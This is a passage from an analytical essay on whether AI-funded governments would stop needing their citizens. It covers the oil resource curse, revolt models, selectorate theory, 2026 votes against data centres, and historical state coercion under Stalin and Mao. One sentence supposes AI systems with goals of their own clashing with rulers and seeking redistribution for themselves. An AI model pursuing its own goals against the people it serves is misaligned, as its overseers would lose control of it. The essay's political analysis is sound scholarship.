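Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Very long records aren't much help, because no country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with that much oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as those without it. After 1980, dictatorships without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The gap remained when Andersen and Ross used fixed effects.

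They attribute the change to ownership. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money went to the state. This is probably the most useful finding for thinking about AI, because it suggests that a valuable resource helps a ruler only when the ruler controls the income. But the evidence is hard to interpret, because oil prices also rose enormously in the same decade, so governments took a larger share of a much larger sum. The earlier owners were also foreigners who took their profits abroad, so we can infer little about a country where the owners live and vote.

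In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner narrow the claim further, arguing that the political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and two major producers, Indonesia and Mexico, democratised at the end of the last century. They also think the small Gulf monarchies distort the statistics through survivorship bias. If oil helped a tiny sheikhdom survive as a separate country, that sheikhdom appears in the data as an oil-rich autocracy, while a similar one without oil may have been absorbed by a larger neighbour and so does not appear at all. When they correct for this, they find no curse, and oil may even have helped some new democracies to last.

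Ross's later summary was also narrower than his original claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships is much weaker. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

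If AI resembles oil, people in existing autocracies have the most reason to worry. But oil tests only part of the dependence argument. Oil revenue frees a government from depending on taxpayers, but the government still needs police, soldiers and clerks, and no oil state has been able to do without all three at once.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Three oil producers show how differently countries can turn out with the same source of income. Norway has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an inquisitive press long before it found oil. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but it has never had to manage without its taxpayers, since it raises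 most of its revenue from sources other than oil.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, on whom Drago and Laine rely, compared a more closely matched pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor around 1970, had long-ruling autocrats and later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over roughly the same period, because a small circle around the president kept most of the money.

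Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. An autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to build hospitals. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and most of the other Gulf monarchies also had reason to fear unrest. Drago and Laine reply that such generosity would not survive advanced AI, because a government with good enough surveillance and armed drones would no longer need to fear a revolt.

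That may be true of a new autocracy, but Oman's record is a little more encouraging. The Dhofar rebellion was over by the mid-1970s, but child mortality kept falling for more than thirty years afterward. Once people have hospitals, they expect to keep them, and closing them might bring back the threat that led the ruler to open them. A ruler may also prefer to govern a healthy country, if it costs him little.

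The Gulf monarchies are another problem for the dependence argument. Their private companies rely heavily on migrant workers, who have few political rights and can usually be deported. Citizens, whose labour those companies need much less, receive the subsidies and the comfortable government jobs. If governments simply looked after the people whose work they needed, the migrants would receive these benefits instead. Citizenship seems to protect people's living standards there even when their work does not. But it gives them little power, since they cannot vote their monarchs out.

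### When does revolt pay?

Eibl and Hertog's explanation rests on an idea that the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed into a general theory of democracy. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) divide society into a small elite and a much larger group of citizens, and assume that the two groups want different policies. They distinguish *de jure* power, which political institutions give to a group, from *de facto* power, which comes from what the group can do by force. Citizens of a dictatorship have no vote, but they may still be able to overthrow the government.

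Suppose a country's total income is 1 and the elite receives a share θ, leaving 1 − θ for the citizens. A revolt destroys a share μ of the economy, and if it succeeds, the citizens divide the remaining 1 − μ. Acemoglu (2026), in the MIT lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, assumes that every revolt succeeds. The citizens then gain from revolting if 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which means that the elite's share is larger than the share the revolt would destroy.

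To see what AI might change, it helps to add a chance of success, p, and to assume that failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolt then pays if

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

The figures below are invented.

| Situation | p | μ | θ | Expected from revolt | From accepting | Does revolt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite takes 60%, revolt always succeeds | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Elite takes 95%, revolt always succeeds | 1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes |
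| Elite takes 95%, automated forces protect it | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |
| Cheap new weapons help the rebels | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Yes |
| The new weapons also do more damage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |

Citizens are treated far worse in the third row than in the first, yet they have less reason to revolt. Greater inequality alone would make a revolt more attractive because citizens would have less to lose. But if automated forces reduce the chance of success enough, the elite can take almost everything. With these figures, a revolt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above about 8%.

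The model deals only with shares of income. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a 5% share would be worth more than the 40% citizens had before, so those who gave up on revolt might still be richer than earlier generations. Real rebels also risk death, which is worse than an income of zero, and they often care about dignity or religion as well as money.

An elite that fears revolt could pay citizens more instead of granting democracy, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens have no reason to believe the payments will last. Suppose citizens now receive 0.4 of national income and would receive 0.6 every year after a revolt. They are strong enough to revolt this year but do not expect another chance for ten years. The elite offers them 0.7. If it goes back to paying 0.4 once the danger passes, they will receive 0.7 for one year and 0.4 for nine, a total of 4.3. A revolt would bring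 them 6 over the same ten years, so they should refuse the offer.

Giving citizens the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves and keep receiving 0.7, for a total of 7. The elite would rather keep 0.3 than lose everything in a revolt. In this theory, democracy turns a temporary ability to revolt into a lasting share of power. If citizens could threaten a revolt every year, the elite would have to keep paying them anyway, and citizens would need the vote less.

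If people expect forces automated with AI to end the threat of revolt for good, a government's promise to support them generously afterwards is worth very little. While they can still put pressure on the government, they would do better to insist on rights that are hard to revoke. Autocrats who expect to be safe from revolt in a few years may decide to wait rather than grant such rights.

The theory is less informative about countries that are already democracies, where the owners of AI do not set the tax rate. Acemoglu's basic version treats democracy as irreversible once the elite has granted it, but Acemoglu and Robinson also set out to explain reversals, including the coups that ended many Latin American democracies. Machines that protected an elite against revolt could also help it take the vote away.

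### The case that governments would still need citizens

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think today's pessimists underestimate markets and elections. They compare these pessimists to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial society but did not foresee how democracies would respond. If AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution, and Goldstein and Salib expect they would get it.

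Goldstein and Salib also doubt that human work would lose its value. Suppose an AI system is better than any person at both designing drugs and answering letters. If there are not enough AI systems to do all the useful work, it makes sense to use them to design drugs and pay people to answer letters. Wages could then rise as AI improved, because AI's time would become more valuable. Goldstein and Salib admit that this would no longer hold if AI and people competed for the same scarce land and energy, or if AI ran out of more valuable things to do. Their argument is a reason to be less confident that governments will ever be able to do without workers, but it is hard to rely on because it assumes AI is scarce, and companies can keep building more.

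They answer the comparison with oil directly by citing the definition of a rentier state. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped define the term in 1987, held that few citizens produce such a state's income, and that the money comes from abroad and goes directly to the government. Income from inside the country was not enough, however large it was. A government that taxed AI companies at home would therefore not meet his definition.

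Goldstein and Salib are right about Beblawi, but an AI-driven economy could still free a government from depending on its citizens. Foreign money matters in the theory because a government can collect it without the cooperation of its own people. A state-owned data centre with a staff of fifty could give a government similar independence, even if its customers were local companies. A country that leads in AI might also earn a great deal from customers abroad, which would bring it closer to Beblawi's definition than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

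Goldstein and Salib's other arguments are stronger. If private citizens own the AI, the government still has to tax them. These owners could refuse to pay or threaten to shut down production, just as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib think it makes little difference that the tax would fall on capital instead of labour.

They also draw on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003. It explains how leaders spend money by the size of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. In a country with a million voters and a budget of $10 billion, a leader who needs only 1,000 supporters can give each of them $10 million and ignore everyone else. A leader who needs just over half the voters could give each supporter only about $20,000. Good hospitals and schools might be worth more than that to each supporter, so the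 leader has a reason to provide them, and everyone else benefits too.

This calculation is the same whoever produces the $10 billion. Even if AI produced all of it, an elected leader would still need more than half the votes. As long as elections decide who governs, that is a good answer to the claim that a government funded by AI would have little incentive to represent its citizens. In an autocracy, however, the winning coalition consists of people such as generals, police chiefs and party officials, and the same theory implies that a ruler who could replace many of them with machines would have fewer people to please.

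Selectorate theory also implies that leaders would prefer a smaller coalition if they could get one, because it is cheaper to keep happy. Goldstein and Salib mostly take the size of the coalition as given by the constitution. They point out that withdrawing the vote takes either broad consent or a coup, which has made it difficult in the past. A coup is difficult partly because it needs so many people's cooperation, and AI might reduce that dependence.

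They think new technology could help rebelling citizens as well as governments, for instance by making powerful weapons cheap. The last two rows of the table show why this is not much comfort. Weapons that double the rebels' chance of success may also destroy so much that winning is no longer worthwhile. A ruler might still fear a few people willing to cause destruction for its own sake, but could just as easily respond by increasing surveillance as by improving pensions.

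They also suggest that AI systems with goals of their own might come into conflict with rulers and want redistribution for themselves. The government would then depend on cooperation again, but from the AI systems rather than its citizens. Citizens would benefit only if they and the AI systems happened to want the same things.

### Who would own the AI?

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democracy might work very differently depending on who owns AI, and their reply is much more convincing in some cases than in others.

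A government would depend least on taxpayers if it owned the AI. If it ran the data centres itself, it would not have to tax anybody, so no owner could threaten to withhold payment. The Gulf monarchies were in a similar position after they took control of their oil. Goldstein and Salib note that Norway's government remains responsive to its people despite the country's large and partly nationalised oil resource, because it needs the voters' consent and because it needs private companies to help extract the oil. Advanced AI might remove the need for the companies. The need for voters' consent might be enough to keep Norway's government responsive, but a one-party state would not need that consent.

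If a few companies own the AI, the government depends on them but not on most of its citizens. If three companies paid 80% of all taxes, for example, their owners could meet the finance minister whenever they liked, while an unemployed electrician could not. Goldstein and Salib argue that the electrician is safer than this suggests, because a small group of very rich owners is easy to outvote. A majority could tax the companies heavily, or expropriate them and share out the proceeds. They note that democracies have long taxed their highest earners at high rates.

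That threat is real, but a government that expropriated the companies would then own the AI. Voters would no longer depend on three companies, but they would have created the kind of state in which they have the least economic leverage. Heavy taxation avoids this problem, so it looks like the better policy. But the companies might be hard to tax if the government relied on them to run its tax office and its army.

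Some evidence from the United States suggests that private ownership does not entirely prevent the political effects of resource wealth. Smith and Waldner describe a 2008 study by Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe of American states with large oil and coal industries, where private companies own the resource. Those states had lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. The effects were fairly mild, though. Governors won by larger margins, but the states remained democracies, and they belonged to a larger democracy whose courts and federal government they did not control.

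The reply is strongest if millions of people own AI systems that do valuable work. The government would then need money from a large part of the population, as it does now. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to help bring this about, because people who receive enough money can buy a share of the AI. But voters would have to win the redistribution before they had the economic power that is supposed to protect them. They may well do so in a working democracy, though broad ownership is unlikely to come about this way in a country where elections are already failing.

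Owning AI would not give people quite the same power as doing the work. When a million workers go on strike, the government can threaten them, but it still needs them to do their jobs. If a million people refuse to pay tax on their AI systems, a government with automated police could seize the systems and keep them running. Governments have usually had good reasons not to seize property on this scale, because investors stop investing and skilled managers leave. Those reasons would be weaker if the government could use AI to manage what it took and to build more.

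Citizens' leverage over the government would depend largely on what they owned. A pensioner with shares in an AI company receives dividends but cannot shut down its systems, and even millions of such shareholders could not organise a stoppage without the managers' cooperation. A farmer who owns her robots can stop them herself, and a government that wanted to seize such robots would have to send people or machines to thousands of separate farms.

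## If a government did not need its people, why would it coerce them?

A government that wanted a farmer's robots would have a reason to coerce her, but its reason for coercing someone with no robots and no job is less clear. Stalin's and Mao's governments forced people to work because they needed the labour to catch up with richer countries. If machines did the work, a government could ignore its people, or pay them to stay content, as several oil monarchies have done.

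In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk in which elites no longer depend on the population. They might neglect everyone else and withdraw into isolated households served by machines. Carvalho adds that they might see no reason for other people to exist once machines could provide the same services with less energy. But having no reason to keep people alive is different from having a reason to harm them. Imprisoning or killing millions of people takes effort, and an elite that has withdrawn from society needs some motive to do it.

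### Need and obstruction

A government's reasons to coerce people depend mostly on whether it needs their work and whether they can obstruct its plans. They might do so by striking, voting a project down, cutting a power line or just living on land the government wants. A government that cared only about its own interests would behave roughly as follows.

| | People can obstruct | People cannot obstruct |
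|---|---|---|
| **Government needs their work** | Bargain: offer wages, rights or a say in decisions | Extract: force them to work or tax them heavily |
| **Government does not need their work** | Pacify: buy them off or repress them | Neglect: spend little on them and leave them alone |

Dockers who can close a port get a pay rise because a closure would cost the government more than the rise. If the government needs workers but they cannot organise a strike, it can take most of what they produce and leave them just enough to keep working. Unemployed people who can block a motorway produce nothing worth taking, so the government only wants them to stop blocking it. If they can't block anything, the government would be wasting money by repressing them.

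Borretti's online essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* proposes a similar rule, that a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either fight or withhold their work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered and poor to use that leverage. Borretti expects AI to do the vital work, fight the wars and watch everyone closely enough to stop them organising. People would then be unneeded and unable to obstruct the government, and the table's prediction for that case is neglect.

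That prediction is less comforting than it looks, because people may be unable to obstruct a government only because it is already coercing them. In Borretti's account, the Soviet state needed its workers but censored and monitored their communications so thoroughly that they couldn't act together. If a government stopped watching a population it didn't need, those people might soon be able to obstruct it again.

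### When force is cheaper than payment

A government could pacify people with money or with police, and the table doesn't show which it would choose. Suppose it wants to build a power station where some families live. It can accept the delay, pay the families to leave or force them out, and it chooses whichever costs least. The cost of force includes lawsuits and lost votes as well as police. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

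| Situation | Delay | Payment | Force | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign race | 50 | 20 | 40 | Pay |
| A race with a rival | 500 | 100 | 40 | Force |
| No race, but AI makes force cheap | 50 | 20 | 10 | Force |
| A race, but voters punish force | 500 | 100 | 300 | Pay |

Rivalry can therefore cause coercion even when the government does not need anyone's labour. A race makes delay more harmful to the government, and families who know this can hold out for more money. If they still asked for only 20, the government would pay them with or without a race. So rivalry leads to force mainly when people raise their price, refuse to sell or take too long to negotiate with.

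If force is cheap, a government may coerce its people rather than pay them, even without a rival. Economic growth makes paying them easier to afford. Giving 300 million people $20,000 a year costs $6 trillion, which is a fifth of a $30 trillion economy but only 2% of one ten times larger. A rival that gave its people nothing could spend that 2% on weapons, but such a small advantage would rarely decide which state survived.

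### What unneeded people could still do

People who do no useful work can still obstruct a government, most obviously by voting. A million unemployed voters could raise taxes on the owners of AI or remove the president. A ruler who expects to lose an election may think that rigging the count would cost less than buying them off.

Strikes would matter much less. Borretti points out that little would happen if every podcaster stopped work, and expects many of the jobs that survive automation to be in care, teaching, hospitality and the arts. About 80% of the French economy is services, but the workers in the rest of it can still paralyse the country. On this view, an office worker today benefits from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, and would lose that benefit when machines replaced them. Borretti admits that the argument is hard to falsify, because it is consistent with countries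 staying democratic until machines take over the last vital jobs.

Until then, a government would depend on a shrinking group of people, perhaps the electricians who connect data centres to the grid. They could ask for a great deal, and the government might prefer to ban their strikes rather than meet their demands. In 1981 President Reagan told striking air traffic controllers to return within 48 hours or lose their jobs, and then fired more than 11,000 of them. Their work was essential, but supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going. AI could replace strikers in many more jobs, which would let governments carry out such threats with less disruption.

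People without jobs can still commit sabotage, and it doesn't take many of them. Power lines run for hundreds of miles through open country, and one person with a rifle can damage a transformer. A government that depended on machines might worry about sabotage more than it ever worried about strikes, and since it couldn't know in advance who would do it, it would have a reason to watch everyone. This seems a more likely motive for mass surveillance than wanting to make people work.

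People would also still use land, water and electricity that the owners of machines might want. This would matter more as those resources became scarcer. A country with plenty of sunshine and desert has little to gain by evicting people, but one with an overloaded grid might ration household electricity to keep its data centres running.

This reasoning does not cover rulers whose own beliefs lead them to coerce people. Nazi Germany murdered Jewish workers, including skilled ones in its arms factories, during a desperate wartime labour shortage. The government needed their work and they could do very little to obstruct it, so the table would have predicted extraction. A ruler with such beliefs and an automated economy could act on them without even harming the economy.

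### People whose land was worth more than their labour

Some governments and landowners in the past wanted what people had but not their work. In the 1820s the Cherokee held land in Georgia and neighbouring states that white settlers wanted for farms and, later in the decade, for gold. Cherokee leaders resisted by legal means, writing a constitution, lobbying Congress and petitioning against removal. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee territory, but Georgia ignored the ruling.

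In 1835 federal negotiators signed a treaty with a small faction that had no authority to speak for the Cherokee nation, and promised $5 million for the land. Most Cherokee rejected the treaty. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up families at gunpoint and holding them in camps before the journey west. Of the roughly 16,000 people forced to leave, perhaps 4,000 died. The federal government, the state of Georgia and the settlers all took part in the coercion. The Cherokee could delay removal for years, but they could not make it difficult enough for the government to give up.

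Elsewhere in the South, planters brought enslaved people to grow cotton on land that other Native nations had lost. White Southerners coerced Native nations for their land and enslaved people for their labour. Rivalry between countries also played a small part in removal. In 1830 President Andrew Jackson told Congress that white settlement would strengthen the south-western frontier against invasion, though removal would probably have gone ahead without this argument.

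In the Highland Clearances, which lasted from the mid-eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, private landlords did most of the coercing. They evicted small tenants because sheep farmers would pay more rent. Courts and sheriff's officers, and sometimes soldiers, enforced the evictions. At first, many landlords moved people to the coast, where they needed workers to gather kelp, a seaweed used to make soap and glass. To keep those workers, landlords supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. When kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, they began to encourage people to leave. In the 1840s, the potato famine struck and a new poor law exposed landlords to larger bills for relief. Some then shipped their tenants to Canada, in a few cases by force.

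The Highland case fits the table unusually well because the same class of landlords first tried to stop people leaving, then drove them out as their labour lost value. It also suggests that a claim on public money can make people a target. But the landlords wanted rent and were not competing with a foreign power, and the British state's role was mostly to enforce their property rights.

Neither case closely resembles a modern democracy, because the United States treated the Cherokee as a separate people without votes and few Highland tenants could vote. Many of the small Highland tenants, known as crofters, gained the vote in 1884 after several years of rent strikes and land occupations, and Parliament gave crofters security of tenure in 1886. Land is also a weaker motive for coercion than it was, because AI needs fairly little of it, whereas sheep farming needed whole valleys. But AI may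 need much of a region's electricity.

### The votes against data centres

Americans have recently obstructed the building of AI infrastructure on a large scale. On 3 November 2026 they voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) instead uses Ballotpedia's count of 34 restrictive measures and 13 favourable ones. Voters approved 33 of the restrictive measures and none of the favourable ones. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, most often because of the water and energy it would use.

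Defenders of the data-centre build-out present it as part of a race with China. In Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026), two former senators urged Congress to avoid a "misguided panic" so that America could win. The Washington Examiner quoted Senator John Fetterman as refusing to "help hand the lead in AI to China". A data centre employs few people once it is running, so its owners need a town's land, water and power far more than its workers. If rivalry makes governments coerce people who are in the way, the build-out is a reasonable place to look for early signs.

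Before the vote, President Trump wrote that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". That would be a threat if the federal government meant to make them poor, for instance by withholding grants. If it was a prediction about jobs and tax revenue, it was an argument, though a rude one. Days after the vote, Trump was still urging states to build data centres, as Kang (2026) reported in *AI data centers*. On 3 December he signed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, but Hunter notes that data centres typically don't need federal permits, so state and local governments still make most of the decisions.

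In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a moratorium on state and local AI rules. The moratorium would have stopped local governments from restricting data centres, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by the advocacy group Center for American Progress Action, but it did not become law. Overruling a town does not in itself coerce its residents, but it would put the police on the developer's side if residents then blocked a data centre's gates.

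Some states have told municipalities to process data center permits faster and limited their grounds for refusal, according to *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* in The Regulatory Review. But South Dakota passed a law in March that stops the state from overriding local restrictions (Haiar 2026, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*). In August, the governor of Texas paused new connections to the grid, and Pennsylvania's governor required local approval before the state would issue permits, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026).

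In Ohio, where all 21 local measures passed, the governor had already frozen a tax break for new data centres. *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that a bill to end new awards of the tax break had its first hearing two weeks after the vote, and that the governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a conditional moratorium on construction. The advocacy group Policy Matters Ohio objected to other bills that it said would weaken Acton's power to regulate (Stein, 2026, *Voters want data center regulation*). Limiting a governor's powers just before she takes office may be underhanded, but it is ordinary politics.

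The nearest thing to coercion was a company's lawsuit. A developer sued Hill County, apparently the first county in Texas to pass a data center moratorium, for $100 million in damages (San Angelo LIVE!, *Texas County Rescinds Data Center Moratorium After $100M Lawsuit*, 2026). The county withdrew the moratorium in June and gave developers a checklist of requirements instead (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). A rural county may give way to a claim that size even if it expects to win, though this was not extortion, because a court would have decided whether the county owed anything.

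These responses were bargaining, lobbying and litigation. Arresting peaceful campaigners or forcing them to sell their homes would be coercion. Permit laws and speeches provide little evidence of how often either has happened.

Officials had good reasons to bargain, since they still needed these people's taxes and votes. A single refusal also did little harm, because a developer that one village turned away could try the next. That is becoming harder. Hunter cites a University of Virginia research group that has reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states, many of which expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027. If towns renew them and the delays become serious, officials who believe in the race will have a stronger motive to override them. In many states the legislature could do so without arresting anyone, because it gave towns their planning powers and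 can take them back.

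## When have states coerced their people in order to keep up with rivals?

American officials have mostly bargained with towns that refuse data centres, although many officials believe they are in a race with China. Earlier governments that feared falling behind sometimes treated their own people far worse. The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao used force to industrialise quickly in peacetime. Japan, the United States and Britain coerced their people during wars, some much more severely than others. All five governments justified their actions by citing foreign rivals, and historians disagree about how far to believe them.

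### The Soviet Union, 1927–1941

In May 1927 British police raided the Soviet trade delegation in London, and Britain broke off diplomatic relations. The following month a Russian monarchist killed the Soviet envoy to Poland. Stalin suspected that Britain had arranged the murder to start a war between Poland and the Soviet Union. *In the Shadow of the War* (Whitewood 2019) uses Soviet archives to argue that Poland posed no credible military danger in the 1920s. The political police kept alarming the leadership with reports about a Polish underground network that no longer existed. Maksim Litvinov, the deputy foreign minister, told Stalin twice in early 1927 that Poland did not threaten war, but Stalin was not convinced. Soviet policy caused some of the hostility that did exist. *The 'war scare' of 1927 and the birth of the defence-industry complex* (Simonov 2000) argues that Britain and Japan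 objected more to Soviet support for the revolution in China than to communism in Russia.

The scare still exposed real weaknesses. Soviet intelligence estimated that the Red Army would need five to ten years before it could fight a mobile war against Poland. The army needed modern weapons, which required steel and foreign machinery, and the government paid for much of the machinery by exporting grain. The government also needed to store grain for the army. In July 1928 Stalin told party leaders that the reserve had to last at least the first six months of a war, so that the state would not have to fight its own peasants for bread while it was fighting the Poles.

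Stalin's best-known case for speed is *The Tasks of Business Executives* (1931), a speech to industrial managers who had just promised to raise output by 45% in a year. The previous year's increase was 25%, which missed its target. Stalin blamed all of Russia's defeats, from the Mongols to the Japanese, on backwardness. He said the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." He left out the wars that backward Russia had won, including the one against Napoleon.

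From late 1929, Soviet officials forced peasants to give up their land and animals to collective farms, from which the state could take grain more easily. In 1930 and 1931 they deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, the party's name for supposedly rich peasants. In December 1932, as famine spread, the government introduced internal passports for townspeople but refused them to most peasants, who could no longer legally move to a city. The next month it ordered the police to turn back peasants leaving Ukraine and the north Caucasus to look for food.

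Soviet factory workers lost much of their freedom in June 1940, when a decree made it a crime to leave a job without permission or to arrive more than twenty minutes late. Courts convicted about two million people under it in the first six months. Most of them stayed at their workplaces on reduced pay, because the state wanted their labour.

The famine of 1931–33 killed far more people than the deportations did. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft put the deaths across the Soviet Union at 5.5 to 6.5 million. Robert Conquest, who wrote before the archives opened, estimated about 8 million. For Ukraine alone, Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao’s Famine* (2017) follows Anne Applebaum in giving about 3.9 million, out of a population of 31 million. Conquest thought Stalin had used hunger deliberately against Ukrainians, while Davies and Wheatcroft thought he had caused the famine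 unintentionally, through ruthless and mistaken policies. Stalin (1933), reporting on the results of the five-year plan while millions of people were starving, quoted a *New York Times* verdict that collectivisation was "a ghastly failure" and had brought Russia to the verge of famine. He presented it as an example of hostile foreign opinion.

Heavy industry did grow very fast, and the Soviet Union later produced more tanks and aircraft than Germany and defeated it. Stalin's speech was less prophetic than it looks. Germany did invade almost exactly ten years later, in June 1941, but Hitler was not yet in power in 1931, and the country Stalin chiefly feared never attacked. It is also unclear how much the coercion contributed. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that central planning sped up growth but that collectivisation added little to it. Peasants killed roughly half of the country's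 livestock rather than hand it over. Stalin also had many of his senior officers shot in 1937 and 1938, which is hard to explain as preparation for war.

Rivalry was one of several causes. Party leaders had been arguing since 1923, before the scare, about how fast to industrialise and who should pay for it, according to Saylor Academy's *1924: Industrialization Debate*. Whitewood lists other motives, including disappointing growth under the earlier, more market-friendly policy, poor harvests in 1927 and 1928, and the belief that socialism needed a large state-owned industry. But he thinks historians have underestimated the fear of Poland.

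Stalin himself doubted that war was close, and told railway workers in March 1927 that there would be none that year. According to Shinji Yokote, the historian Sontag concluded that the leaders were really afraid and also used the fear against their opponents in the party. An episode from 1930 fits that conclusion, since Stalin seems to have believed in a foreign plot while helping to shape the evidence for it. After reading the interrogation of a professor accused of plotting with foreign powers, he told the head of the political police to press the professor on why the invasion had been postponed. He thought the answers would be useful in a propaganda campaign abroad.

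The fear of invasion also made hungry peasants look like an enemy's allies to the government, although the foreign threat barely existed. By the autumn of 1927 the police were reporting rumours of war together with threats of peasant uprisings, and *The 1927 Soviet War Scare* argues that this made compromise with the peasants much less likely. Velikanova (2013) describes widespread defeatism that year and sees the state's use of punishment outside the courts as an early example of how Stalin ruled through emergencies. In August 1932, as collectivisation caused unrest, Stalin warned a colleague that they might lose Ukraine to Poland.

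### China's Great Leap Forward, 1958–1962

Mao cared about China's rank in the world and within the communist bloc, as well as its security. In Moscow in November 1957, after Khrushchev had promised that the Soviet Union would overtake America in fifteen years, Mao announced that China would overtake Britain in the same time. The slogan of the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was also about Britain, even though Britain was not threatening China. China's more obvious enemies were the United States, which it had recently fought in Korea, and the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which American forces protected.

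China was also far behind its rivals. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) cites estimates that put its output per person in 1957 at under 4% of America's, the lowest of the 69 countries with figures. The government wanted steel, many workers for dams and canals, and grain to feed the cities and trade abroad for machinery. It put almost the whole rural population into communes, where people ate in canteens and officials assigned their work. Millions of farmers made mostly useless steel in small furnaces while crops rotted in the fields. A law of January 1958 tied people to the place where the state had registered them, and local militias beat those who hid food or tried to leave.

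Officials who wanted to please their superiors exaggerated harvests. In one year, according to EBSCO, the government announced 375 million tons of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. If the state had taken a quarter of the announced harvest, it would have collected about 94 million tons, nearly half of what farmers had grown.

Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely. Specialist demographers had put it at between 18 and 32.5 million before Frank Dikötter published *Mao's Great Famine* in 2010 and claimed at least 45 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated about 36 million. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* treats Dikötter's and Yang's figures as equally plausible and notes that many of the deaths were violent. James C. Scott, writing about Yang's book *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books, called Dikötter's estimate higher than most experts' but "not preposterous".

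Ó Gráda is more sceptical, with good reason. Historians estimate a famine's death toll by subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway, and Dikötter assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand. The rate had been about 25 per thousand just after the revolution, and Ó Gráda doubts it could have fallen so far in under a decade. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed rate by 1 per thousand lowers the toll by 650,000 deaths a year, or 2.6 million over four years. A few writers aligned with the Communist Party go much further. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Advancing a milder version of Mao’s calamities* describes the mathematician Sun Jingxian's claim that at most 2.5 million people died of hunger, which is far below anything demographers have found.

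The policy failed even by its own standards. In January 1961 Mao told party leaders that building socialism should take half a century, and the government was already moving workers out of industry and back to the land. Bad weather had also reduced the harvests. One economist blamed drought and floods for most of the shortfall in 1960 and 1961, but still thought farming would have slumped without them.

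Ó Gráda attributes the Great Leap Forward to utopian excitement and "a revolutionary impatience to catch up quickly", and thinks Mao miscalculated recklessly but did not knowingly starve people. Impatience to catch up is a form of rivalry, but rivalry doesn't explain why peasants had to eat in canteens. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argues that the causation partly ran the other way. In August 1958 Mao's army began shelling islands held by Taiwan, and Christensen thinks Mao wanted the tension to help him mobilise the population for the Leap. If so, Mao was creating a foreign crisis to justify coercion at home. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who was responsible for protecting China from foreign enemies, protested against the Leap in July 1959, and Mao dismissed him.

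### Japan under the 1938 mobilisation law

By 1938, Japan's army had been planning for total war for twenty years. The First World War had convinced it that its old methods of supply were obsolete, and it led the drafting of a 1918 law that let the state turn private industry over to war production, according to JACAR, an official archive of Japan's records on Asia. The government applied that law in full after war broke out with China in 1937, and replaced it in 1938 with the much broader National General Mobilisation Law. By then the army was stuck in China and expected to fight the Soviet Union as well.

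Japan needed weapons, fuel and money, as well as workers to replace the men it had sent to fight, who included thousands of skilled miners. A 1938 law let the government control the economy and conscript labour without consulting parliament. Members of parliament openly criticised the bill but passed it under pressure from the army, according to *National Mobilization Law*.

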